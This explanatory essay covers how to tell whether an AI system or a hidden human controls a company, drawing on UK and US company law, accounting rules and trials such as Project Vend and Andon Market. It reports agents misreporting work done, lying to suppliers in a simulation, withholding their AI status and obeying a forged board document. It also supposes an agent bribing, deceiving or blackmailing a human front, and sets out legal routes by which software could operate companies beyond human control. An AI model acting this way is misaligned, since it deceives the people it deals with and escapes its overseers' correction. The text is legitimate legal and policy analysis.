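# AI-run companies and human fronts: how to tell who is in control

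## What it means to control a company or a government

An AI-run company is a business in which an AI system makes some or all of the decisions that human managers ordinarily make, such as what to buy, from whom and at what price. The system is usually an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and other programs. Companies and governments act through people who hold offices and sign papers, so an AI agent in charge of one would normally still need a person to sign. A human front is a person who holds an office or signs for an organisation while someone or something else makes the decisions.

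People hiding from creditors, tax collectors or the police have long used fronts, putting companies in the names of relatives, employees or paid strangers. Lawyers and accountants have developed ways to find out who is actually in control, but they built those methods to find a hidden human or parent company. Whether the same methods work when the hidden party could be software is a fairly new question.

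### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. Effective control is the ability to determine what happens, whoever holds that right. A sole trader has both. In larger organisations, one party can have formal authority while another has effective control, sometimes for years, without anyone breaking a rule.

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts and go to court separately from its owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, likens a company to the ship of Theseus because it remains the same entity even after every part of it has changed. A company cannot act by itself, so the law assigns its decisions to people at several levels. Shareholders own the company and vote on a few large matters. They delegate the running of the business to a board of directors, as *Directors' duties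 in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, and the board appoints officers, including the chief executive, who do the daily work and sign most of the contracts. According to the same paper, the decision whether to adopt AI belongs to the board, however prominent the chief information officer or the AI ethics committee may be. Officers can be personally liable for what they do on the company's behalf, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats this link to particular people as the way the law can be enforced against the company.

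The example used from here on is an invented British freight broker with 40 employees. It finds lorries for manufacturers and earns the difference between what the manufacturer pays and what the haulier charges. Five investors own the shares, and three directors, including the chief executive, sit on the board. Two years ago the firm installed a planning system, an AI agent that forecasts freight rates, negotiates with hauliers by email and drafts the contracts. Each morning it sends the chief executive a batch of proposals, and she signs them. One is a twelve-month, fixed-price agreement with a single haulier, large enough to bankrupt the firm if market rates fall.

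The chief executive clearly has formal authority over that contract, because the board gave her the power to sign and her signature binds the company. The signature doesn't show whether she also has effective control, because she could have spent a week considering the price or signed without reading the contract.

In a government, formal authority mostly comes from statutes, through which a legislature gives a minister, council or agency the power to decide certain things. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, sets out the usual conditions on how officials exercise that power. They must follow the right procedure, avoid bias, weigh all the relevant considerations and no irrelevant ones, and reach a reasonable or proportionate result. Public authorities also may not "fetter" their discretion, which means that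 officials must consider each case individually and not apply a policy mechanically. The Law Commission worries that officials who habitually rely on an AI system's outputs will in effect fetter their discretion, but it does not claim to know how much reliance is acceptable.

One of its examples shows how little an outsider would see. English councils must house certain children in need, so they must judge whether a young person of uncertain age is a child. The law allows a human official some deference on that judgement. If the official instead copies an AI system's estimate onto the form, the official's name is still at the bottom and the council still holds the legal power. A court could find that the official had stopped deciding without establishing who or what had decided instead. Company law and accounting have gone further in working out who or what is deciding.

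### Three tests of control

Section 250 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* treats anyone who occupies the position of director as a director, whatever their job title. Section 251 also covers people who hold no position, defining a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are "accustomed to act" on. The definition dates from a 1917 statute, according to Witney, a legal scholar who has written on shadow directors' duties, though the name came later. HMRC's *Entitlement to National Minimum Wage*, a page of the UK tax authority's internal manual, more plainly describes a shadow director as someone who is not on the formal list of directors but controls the company's activities to a significant extent.

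This test requires evidence that the directors habitually follow someone's instructions, so a single obeyed order proves little. Under the Act, nobody becomes a shadow director merely because the directors act on that person's professional advice, on instructions given under a statutory function, or on a minister's guidance. Without these exclusions, a company's solicitor or regulator might count as a shadow director. But the exclusions also leave some room for evasion, because a consultant paid to run the freight broker's planning system could try to pass off his instructions as professional advice.

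Accountants meet the problem when they decide which companies belong in a group's accounts, because a parent company might prefer to keep a debt-laden subsidiary off its books. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), IFRS 10 for short, supplies an international rule. An investor controls a company if and only if

- it has power over the company, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that most affect the company's returns;
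- it has exposure, or rights, to variable returns, so that it gains or loses as the company does well or badly;
- it can use the power to change those returns.

For the freight broker, the activities that matter are buying and pricing haulage. The last condition separates a principal from an agent, as accountants use those terms. A manager who makes decisions using powers delegated by others, and mainly for their benefit, is an agent, and may direct everything important without controlling the company.

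IFRS 10 and section 251 give different weight to a track record. Section 251 depends on whether the directors habitually obey someone. Under IFRS 10, an investor with the ability to direct the company has power even if it has never used it, and proof that somebody has been directing the company for years helps but does not settle the matter. The freight broker's chief executive has signed every proposal for two years, so on a test of habit the planning system looks like the one giving orders. On a test of ability, she may have been in control throughout if she could have refused to sign.

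Under IFRS 10, accountants count only "substantive" rights, those that the holder has the practical ability to exercise. The standard lists barriers that can prevent this, and two of them fit the freight broker well: the holder cannot get the information needed to use the right, or no other manager is able and willing to take over. If the firm has let its human buyers go and nobody left can judge a freight forecast, the board has the right to overrule the planning system but little practical ability to do so. Habitual deference can therefore turn into a loss of control as staff leave and skills fade, without any noticeable event. The requirement that rights be practical to exercise seems the part of the three tests most worth applying to AI.

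The standard also ranks the evidence for cases where the rights are unclear. The strongest evidence is the practical ability, without a contractual right, to do things such as choose a company's key managers or push through a significant transaction. A company's dependence on someone's funding, licences or critical technology carries less weight, and economic dependence without other rights gives no power. So the vendor of the planning system would not control the freight broker merely because the broker could not operate without the software.

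The last of the three definitions comes from the fight against money laundering. Criminals can hide assets behind chains of companies and trusts. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* explains that authorities therefore need to identify the beneficial owner, the ultimate natural person (a human being) who exercises influence over the legal entity. Company registers apply this concept through thresholds and filing duties, but it covers control as well as shares. An investigator traces both through the chain of companies until they reach a human.

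Two of these definitions require a person. HMRC notes that a shadow director may be an individual or a company, while a beneficial owner has to be human. An AI system is neither a human nor a company, and the Law Commission states that AI currently has no legal personality. An investigator who proved that the freight broker's directors did whatever the planning system proposed still could not name the system as a shadow director.

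One answer is to ignore the software and look for the people behind it. In Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, the lawyer Jenil Jain considers a similar provision in India's Companies Act. He argues that only a person can give advice, directions or instructions, so responsibility falls on whoever configured the system, deployed it or got used to deferring to it. He cites no court that has applied the section to software. His reading may work well for liability, but it is less convincing as an account of who decided, because the engineer who configured the freight broker's system two years ago has probably never heard of the haulier.

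IFRS 10 is a less obvious case, since it refers to investors and entities and does not require a human. But under the standard, power arises from rights, and somebody has to receive returns. Software without legal personality cannot hold rights or own money. An auditor would most likely disregard the planning system and look at the board and the shareholders, which would be correct as accounting. Someone who wants to know whether the system is in charge can still use the standard's list of evidence, provided they drop the requirement about returns.

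### Four arrangements behind one signature

The chief executive has signed the twelve-month contract with the haulier. At least four different arrangements could lie behind her signature.

1. Open management. The board has resolved that the planning system buys the freight, and has told the hauliers so. The chief executive signs because the hauliers want a human name on the contract. Nobody has the wrong idea about who chose the price.
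2. Deference. The chief executive is supposed to decide, and would say that she does. In the first months she checked each proposal against her own figures. The proposals were good, she was busy, and now she clears the batch before her coffee is cold.
3. Fronting. The AI agent has secured her signature with money, lies or fear. Perhaps a second salary reaches her for as long as the proposals go through. Perhaps she takes her orders by email from a major investor and does not know that the agent writes the emails. Or it has found something in her past and threatened to publish it.
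4. A human behind the machine. One of the five investors writes the planning system's instructions, and has told it to favour a haulier in which he secretly holds a stake. The chief executive and the staff believe that the software picked the best offer.

(These can overlap. A chief executive who defers to the system out of habit may be deferring, without knowing it, to the investor who steers it.)

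Legal scholars have already put forward versions of open management. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a "proxy agency", a European limited company that is the formal legal subject while an AI system directs its operations. The paper presents this as close to existing practice, in which computer systems make operational decisions and human-controlled entities remain formally liable.

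An organisation's description of itself is weak evidence for any of the four. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital group, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023) reports that VITAL "purportedly" had a vote on investments, and that many came to regard it as the world's first robo-director. According to Bar and Bench, the managing partner said that the firm would not invest without VITAL's sign-off. But VITAL never held the office of director. The human directors treated it as an observer and agreed among themselves to make no investment that it did not support. This gave VITAL a veto over one kind of decision, but the veto was more like an internal rule than a board seat, because the directors had created it and could presumably abolish it. Without a list of deals that the partners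 wanted and VITAL stopped, the sign-off rule is very little evidence of who was choosing the investments.

The freight broker's contract is no more informative, because it has the same parties, price, date and genuine signature under all four arrangements. The computer log might also be the same, recording that the planning system drafted the contract at 7:40 and the chief executive approved it at 8:05. Those entries would be accurate even if the investor were secretly in control, because the system really did draft the contract. A council's age assessment has the same weakness, since an official could have signed it under an announced policy of automation, out of habit, under pressure, or on the basis of an estimate that a colleague had secretly arranged for the software to produce.

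The differences lie outside the document, in what the chief executive knew, who stood to gain, and above all what would have happened if she had refused to sign. Under open management, her refusal would go to the board, which could back her or back its own resolution. If she had been deferring to the software but still understood the business, the contract would fall through and she would learn that she had been in control all along. If she were a paid front, she would lose her second salary, and if she had been threatened, the threat might be carried out. The investor with the secret stake would have to try again through the software or contact her directly and reveal himself.

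## How far AI systems have run real businesses

Since 2025 a handful of owners have openly put AI agents in charge of small businesses. Their trials help in judging a business that hides who is in charge, because they give some idea of which decisions an AI agent can make and which acts a person has to perform for it.

Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real work. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, want to measure what agents can handle before agents take over more jobs. They also have a company to promote. Y Combinator, one of its backers, describes the company's aim in its profile *Andon Labs* as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop", and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just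 Fired Its First Human*, could see no clear purpose for the company's shop except marketing. Andon Labs therefore has a reason to play down the help its agents receive. It has been frank about their mistakes, but mistakes are good publicity for a company that tests agents, so it may be less frank about the help.

### The office shop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the first of these trials with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. For about a month in spring 2025, an AI agent nicknamed Claudius managed a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The quoted text leaves the opening balance blank.

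Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging service. Its email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs played the part of the wholesaler without telling Claudius. People from Andon Labs also came to the office to fill the refrigerator.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes. It announced that it would abolish the codes but was offering them again within days. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver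 goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain the episode, but still thought that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" because better tools and models could fix many of the faults.

The next phase partly confirmed this. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, while the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic ranks these routine checks among the most useful changes.

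It also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it wasn't much of an independent check. The two were ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

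Anthropic's staff also confused Claudius about who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to intervene to put Cash in the job.

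Anthropic then handed the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who attacked it more seriously. The newspaper reported that Claudius received an official-looking document, evidently written by another AI system, stating that the board had suspended Cash's "approval authorities" and halted all for-profit vending. Claudius told Cash, the two agents discussed it, and Cash accepted the decision, so everything in the machine became free. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine eventually went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

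The forger had no formal authority over the business but took effective control of its prices by convincing its managers that the board had acted. A human manager could have phoned a director, but an AI agent that receives its information as text through a few channels is unlikely to catch such a forgery unless its owners give it a reliable way to check. Both episodes are a reason to look for people feeding instructions to the software before concluding that it was in control.

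### A shop and a café

Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. The company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. By August Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It worked through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described Luna as effectively the chief executive.

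Customers found many candles but no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It chose a painter for the shopfront who turned out to be in Afghanistan. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking if someone could come in.

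Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop lost about $13,000 early on and, by Luna's estimate, needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The rent alone is roughly $250 a day. The shop had still made no profit by August, and Andon Labs said it had never expected one. In September, according to Slashdot, a visitor from the news site SFGATE found the shop without customers and losing money fast. Andon Labs announced the same month that it would open its platform to others, so outsiders may soon run their own trials.

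The company's café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. It opened on 18 April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the team told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details for itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of both purchases. An early report reposted by Financial Radars put sales at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget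 of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so those figures are little help in judging whether the café could support itself.

Two other projects are outside retail. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, in 2025 and staffed it with AI agents, including the chief executive. By his account, the agents reported work they had not done, were mostly idle until he prompted them, and then sometimes kept messaging each other until he stopped them. The business depended on a person to start and stop the work even though it had no physical stock to handle. Skyfall AI, another start-up, plans to buy an existing company and install an AI chief executive. That would be a harder test, because the company's employees, customers and suppliers would have agreed to deal with human managers.

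### Who dismissed the shop worker?

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, to its knowledge the first time an AI boss had done so. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's role in the decision is less clear-cut in The Next Web's account of the events than in the many headlines that said Luna had made it.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further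 guidance. The site is minor, but if the detail is right, it would matter a good deal because the company would have received a different recommendation before giving that guidance.

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the company would step in only against an illegal or unethical decision. But Andon Labs was the legal employer, so the worker would have kept the job if the company had refused to act on the recommendation. It is not known what would have happened if Luna had insisted on another warning. In practice, the company could have decided either way, and it chose when to raise the question.

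This was close to the reverse of a human front. People had prompted the decision, reviewed it and put it into effect, but it went out under the software's name. Any employer with an unpopular decision to make could find that useful, so investigators should be as skeptical of the claim that "the AI decided" as they would be of a human signature.

The Next Web goes further, but its claim that every important decision at the shop has followed a human prompt seems too strong. Luna chose the stock, and it offered some applicants jobs after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. The only human prompt behind those choices appears to have been the original instruction to open a shop and make a profit.

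### Which acts needed a person

Petersson told USA Today that "we did have to sign the lease" but that Luna otherwise had full autonomy, according to Moneywise. Moneywise also reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, which is hard to reconcile with full autonomy.

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. According to bzh.life, people at the company sort out the wages if Luna cancels a shift. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that the café's website names a conventional company, Vectorview AB, as its operator.

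The company obtained the permits in San Francisco, while the agent, Mona, obtained them in Stockholm. Mona was able to apply for a police permit without BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to prove who they are online, and the application included a sketch that Mona had invented. An identity check would have stopped the agent or forced it to borrow somebody's identity, which is a first step toward using that person as a front.

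Some steps involved a human only because the owners chose to include one. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment interface so that it would have to check with a person before buying anything. A few months later, Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate card. Owners can remove this kind of safeguard whenever they want, but landlords will presumably keep wanting a tenant they can sue.

AI-run businesses need people most constantly for physical work, which gives the worker very little power. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market in June. Customers order by talking to Luna on a wired telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to accept cash or a card. The pair then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

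Few acts therefore legally required a person, and most of them came at the start. A lease lasts three years, and a company needs forming only once. An agent with a bank card might need a willing signatory for only a few hours a year, and it could hire other people for errands through online platforms. This inference rests on a small number of cases and may understate the hidden labour, because press accounts seldom mention small steps such as opening an account on a job site or getting the agent past an identity check. Fortune describes Mona's hiring as autonomous, for example, but readers can't tell how many such steps a person performed.

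### Who knew that an AI was in charge

Some applicants to Andon Market did not know at first that Luna was an AI. Good Morning America quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna disclosed this when asked directly but did not always volunteer it. Luna's stated reason for leaving it out of the job listing was that it would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

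This is the closest either business came to concealing its manager. The reason was an ordinary commercial one, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Andon Labs told Luna to keep quiet. The concealment was also slight, since it ended as soon as somebody raised the matter. Everyone who took a job soon learned who the manager was. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who called the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

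Reports conflict on whether the café's customers know that its manager is an AI. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) claims that most people who order a coffee there do not. But Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes a large screen that explains the experiment and a phone on which customers can talk to Mona, and Euronews (2026) found that many customers came for the AI manager. A few customers may well miss the screen, but the café was open about its AI manager.

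In San Francisco, Andon Market's publicity overstated the position of its AI agent, Luna. The shop's website advertised an "AI-owned" boutique and printed a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but software cannot own a shop, and Andon Labs held the lease. A more modest blog post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes the agent referring some matters to "the Board".

Much less is known about suppliers and officials. Mona set up accounts and contracts with firms that had not volunteered for an experiment, and Willison objects to trials that take up the time of people who never agreed to them, such as the police officers who received the invented sketch. Daily Sabah reports that in an earlier vending-machine simulation, an Andon Labs agent promised refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. An agent with a profit target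 may therefore start deceiving people without being told to, although lying to a supplier in a simulation is very different from hiding who runs a company.

The trials provide modest evidence of competence, and that evidence will date quickly. Claudius improved within months on newer models, and Andon Market's founders planned to replace Luna's model as better ones appeared. The trials provide much less evidence about concealment. The owners wanted the agents to be in charge and told the newspapers about it, so no agent had to win over a reluctant director or mislead an auditor. The owners also supplied the signatures. An agent without a cooperative owner would have to find someone else to sign or acquire a company another way, and its ability to do so would depend more on company law than on its skill at running a shop.

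## How existing company law lets software take charge

An AI agent without a cooperative owner would need a company that has no owner, or one whose owners cannot interfere. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, defends an argument he first made in 2014 that anyone in the United States can already set up such a company. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, are not liable for its debts and can organize its management almost as they please. They set the rules in an operating agreement, a private contract that they normally don't have to file with the state.

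### The zero-member LLC

Each US state has its own LLC statute, and a number of states have based theirs on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model law that was later amended. Bayern's method has four steps.

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody disputes that this is legal, although lawyers once regarded the one-owner company as a loophole.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC will do whatever an algorithm determines. Section 110(a)(3) of the model law allows an operating agreement to govern the company's activities and how it conducts them. Delaware's LLC statute goes further, with a stated policy of giving "maximum effect" to freedom of contract (section 18-1101(b)).
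3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that runs the algorithm and any intellectual property in it. Section 402 of the model law recognises that an LLC can receive property.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members. Under section 701(a)(3) of the model law, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Section 105(c) lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. New York allows 180 days or any other period in the operating agreement (section 701(a)(4)), as Bayern, Burri and colleagues note in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

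The company still exists after the founder leaves, and its operating agreement still ties it to the algorithm. Bayern and colleagues call the idea behind this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle", meaning that an operating agreement can adopt the output of any physical system as the company's own acts. The software is still only property, but when it picks a supplier, that counts as the company's decision and the company owes the money.

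The software need not be advanced. Bayern suggests that an online broker of cloud computing could work this way with 2019 technology. It would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default, but the founder could retain one before leaving. Regulators could still fine the company, and the state could still sue to dissolve it, but nobody inside the company would have the right to overrule the software.

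Recent proposals for companies run by AI are more cautious, since they would keep an owner. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) as a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts and own property in a supervised trial. The AIC was still only a proposal in November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The A-corp, an "algorithmic corporation" that legal scholars proposed the same year, would also have human owners.

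### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer answered Bayern in a series of online essays and a law review article. By Bayern's account, Scherer mainly objects to the last step, arguing that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC. He also takes the statutes' many references to members and managers as a sign that legislators expected people to be in charge, and at one point he relied on New York's use of "him or her" for a manager. His broader argument is that a court would find a company with nobody in it absurd.

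In a 2019 reply, Bayern argues that a definition does not override a statute's working rules. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute sets out conditions under which an LLC survives without members. Virginia and the model law even allow an LLC to be formed without any, so that lawyers can keep "shelf" companies ready for future owners. On the statute's pronouns, Bayern notes that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Bayern adds that a dissolved LLC continues to exist while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years, and that whoever does this need not be a member.

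Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. But a shelf company is meant to get an owner, and the periods of 90 and 180 days give a company that has lost its last member time to find another. A judge could accept Bayern's reading of each clause and still doubt that legislators meant to let a company go without members permanently. Bayern acknowledges that a shelf company is different from one that trades without members.

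His other reply is practical. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot lives there. They object, but they can't sue because they have suffered no legal wrong. Even if a court heard the case, it would struggle to find a sensible remedy, since returning the house to the seller would give him both the house and the money. The problem would be greater with an online business, which might have completed millions of transactions by then.

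This works less well for an LLC that has cheated its customers than for a harmless neighbour, because the customers would have good reason to sue and a judge would have reason to look for the people behind the company. Bayern responds that courts should deal with the fraud and leave the company's form alone. He expected it to remain unclear who could bring such a case, or on what grounds, until companies of this kind existed. He needs only one state's courts to agree with him, though, because other states generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal governance.

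### Owners who cannot interfere

A founder who doubts that an LLC can exist without members can use Bayern's alternative, which is to form two LLCs with the same kind of operating agreement, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company still has a member, so the rules on companies without members don't apply. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, calls the claim that an LLC can exist without members "questionable" but accepts that the paired LLCs would probably work in nearly every state. His agreement on the law is more persuasive because he considers the result dangerous. The dispute over memberless LLCs may therefore matter less than the effort put into it suggests.

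The founder could also leave human members in place and make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, picked almost at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision, or any change to the operating agreement, needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 members to promise to vote no on everything, so at most 980 can vote yes and the algorithm's instructions stand. In a simpler version, four friends agree never to interfere unless all four vote to do so.

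An accountant applying IFRS 10 would have good reason not to count these members' votes as substantive rights. But a founder who stays on as the LLC's only member can, by default, rewrite the operating agreement at any time. The software then keeps its powers only as long as the founder allows, an arrangement Bayern calls fragile.

His final fallback is that a promoter could lie, naming a member who does not exist or has no real role, since outsiders rarely see an operating agreement. This shows how easily people could evade the law rather than what it permits. A real person named as a member but given no real role would again be a human front.

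### The human director

Company law is stricter about corporations, the form that most large US businesses use. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. In the UK, section 155 of the Companies Act requires at least one director to be a natural person. Bayern at first thought that such rules made an autonomous corporation impossible.

LoPucki disagrees, at least about Delaware. The rule in section 141(b) applies to board members, but section 141(a) allows a corporation's founding certificate to provide for some other form of management. To test this, he registered a company called BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provided for management by an LLC instead of a board. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. The registry's acceptance is useful evidence, but it is not a court ruling that the arrangement is valid. LoPucki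 also relies on other scholars who read section 141 the same way. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states follow, likewise allows shareholders to abolish the board by agreement.

The British rule that a company must have at least one human director is harder to avoid. UK law also prevents a subsidiary from holding shares in its parent, so two British companies cannot simply own each other. LoPucki suggests that, under the law as of 2018, a controller could appoint two companies as directors to outvote the human one. But it would be easier to find a human director who follows instructions.

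The natural-person rule creates demand for human fronts because it requires a human director but doesn't ensure that the director makes the decisions. Directors everywhere have a legal duty to act in what they believe to be the company's interests. LoPucki says that a shareholder who dictates their decisions breaks the law in virtually every jurisdiction, but shareholders do it anyway. An industry supplies nominee directors, who sit on a board on behalf of someone else, often undisclosed. One sample contract that LoPucki cites requires the director to act only on the shareholder's "express written instructions" and to resign within seven days of a request. Some nominees instead sign a power of attorney, which allows the real controller to act in their name. The Guardian reported in 2012 that two people were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies, far too many for either to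 have been running them.

Software could become a client of this trade, since it can email written instructions as easily as a person can. In Delaware, if it controlled a majority of the shares, it could also use section 228(a) to dismiss a disobedient director immediately and without notice. But the contracts were presumably written for human clients, and a careful provider would want to know who the client was. The director might also ignore an instruction, or discover that software was sending it and tell somebody.

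The hypothetical freight broker needs at least one human director because it is a British company. If its chief executive began to question the planning system's contracts, an investor who wanted the system left alone could replace her with a nominee. The company would still comply with section 155, and a human would still sign its contracts.

LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the US, including Germany, India, Japan and the Cayman Islands. None allowed a company without members, and five required companies that own other companies to appoint humans to act for them. He concludes that only Switzerland and China gave those humans a role that seemed to require independent judgement. In an Indian limited liability partnership, by contrast, the designated human partners file the documents and are liable for penalties. The requirement still gives prosecutors somebody to pursue, but that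 person may know very little about how the business reached its decisions.

A listed company would be harder for software to take control of. US law requires anyone who controls more than 5% of its shares to disclose the holding, and a controlling shareholder with no human behind it would attract attention. LoPucki thinks software could recruit reputable directors, since such directors already serve at companies where one shareholder can dismiss them. But he accepts that the software would have to commit securities fraud to hide its control.

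### LoPucki's case against algorithmic entities

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company or other legal entity whose decisions an algorithm makes without human participation. The term applies only if the people who built the algorithm can no longer change it. Andon Market would not qualify, because Andon Labs can replace its agent at any time. A company with nominee directors would still count if the directors merely carried out the algorithm's instructions.

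He worries mainly that a company would give software an identity. An algorithm that extorts ransoms by encrypting people's files can already collect the money in bitcoin, but it would have trouble opening a bank account or leasing an office. It could pose as an invented person, but that is fraud, and someone would eventually ask to meet that person. A company is legal and familiar, and it can send a different employee to each meeting without raising suspicion.

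Bayern had argued that this adds little, because software can already do all these things with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki replies that the collaborator is a safeguard. Most people limit how much harm they will do, the police can threaten them with prison, and a criminal who wants ten more collaborators has to recruit them. Software can be copied in moments, and a new company costs little. LoPucki therefore expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where those advantages matter most. He offers no cases, and his prediction assumes that the software is indifferent to the people it harms, but his reply does identify the safeguards that a company loses when its founder leaves.

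He blames four features of corporate law for the exposure:

- Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of US LLCs and of most other types of legal entity in most countries.
- Entities can quickly and easily move from one legal regime to another.
- Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the entities they register, and so cannot tell which ones have no human controller.
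- Governments compete to sell registrations, and since entities can leave so easily, it is virtually impossible for any one government to regulate algorithmic control.

The claim that software can lawfully control a company is strongest for the United States. Elsewhere, it often depends on human directors who obey the software, and LoPucki says that dominating directors is unlawful. His account of migration is more convincing. A company can form a second company abroad, sell it everything and dissolve, without physically moving its operations. But local courts can still reach the property and bank balances that remain, and he concedes that governments can seize local assets or make foreign companies accept conditions before they do business.

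LoPucki's account of secrecy is out of date because US disclosure rules have changed more than once since 2018. The underlying difficulty remains that an algorithmic entity required to name its human controllers can either disclose that it has none or falsely name someone. LoPucki thinks such disclosure is probably the best available way to detect these entities, partly because investigators report that front men usually confess when confronted.

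He is pessimistic mainly because jurisdictions compete for company registrations. Company fees and taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s, so the state has a strong reason not to drive companies away. "Virtually impossible" still seems too strong. Governments have many of the powers they would need but have mostly chosen not to use them, and a serious crime by a company with nobody in it might persuade them to.

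### Manfred and Aineko LLC

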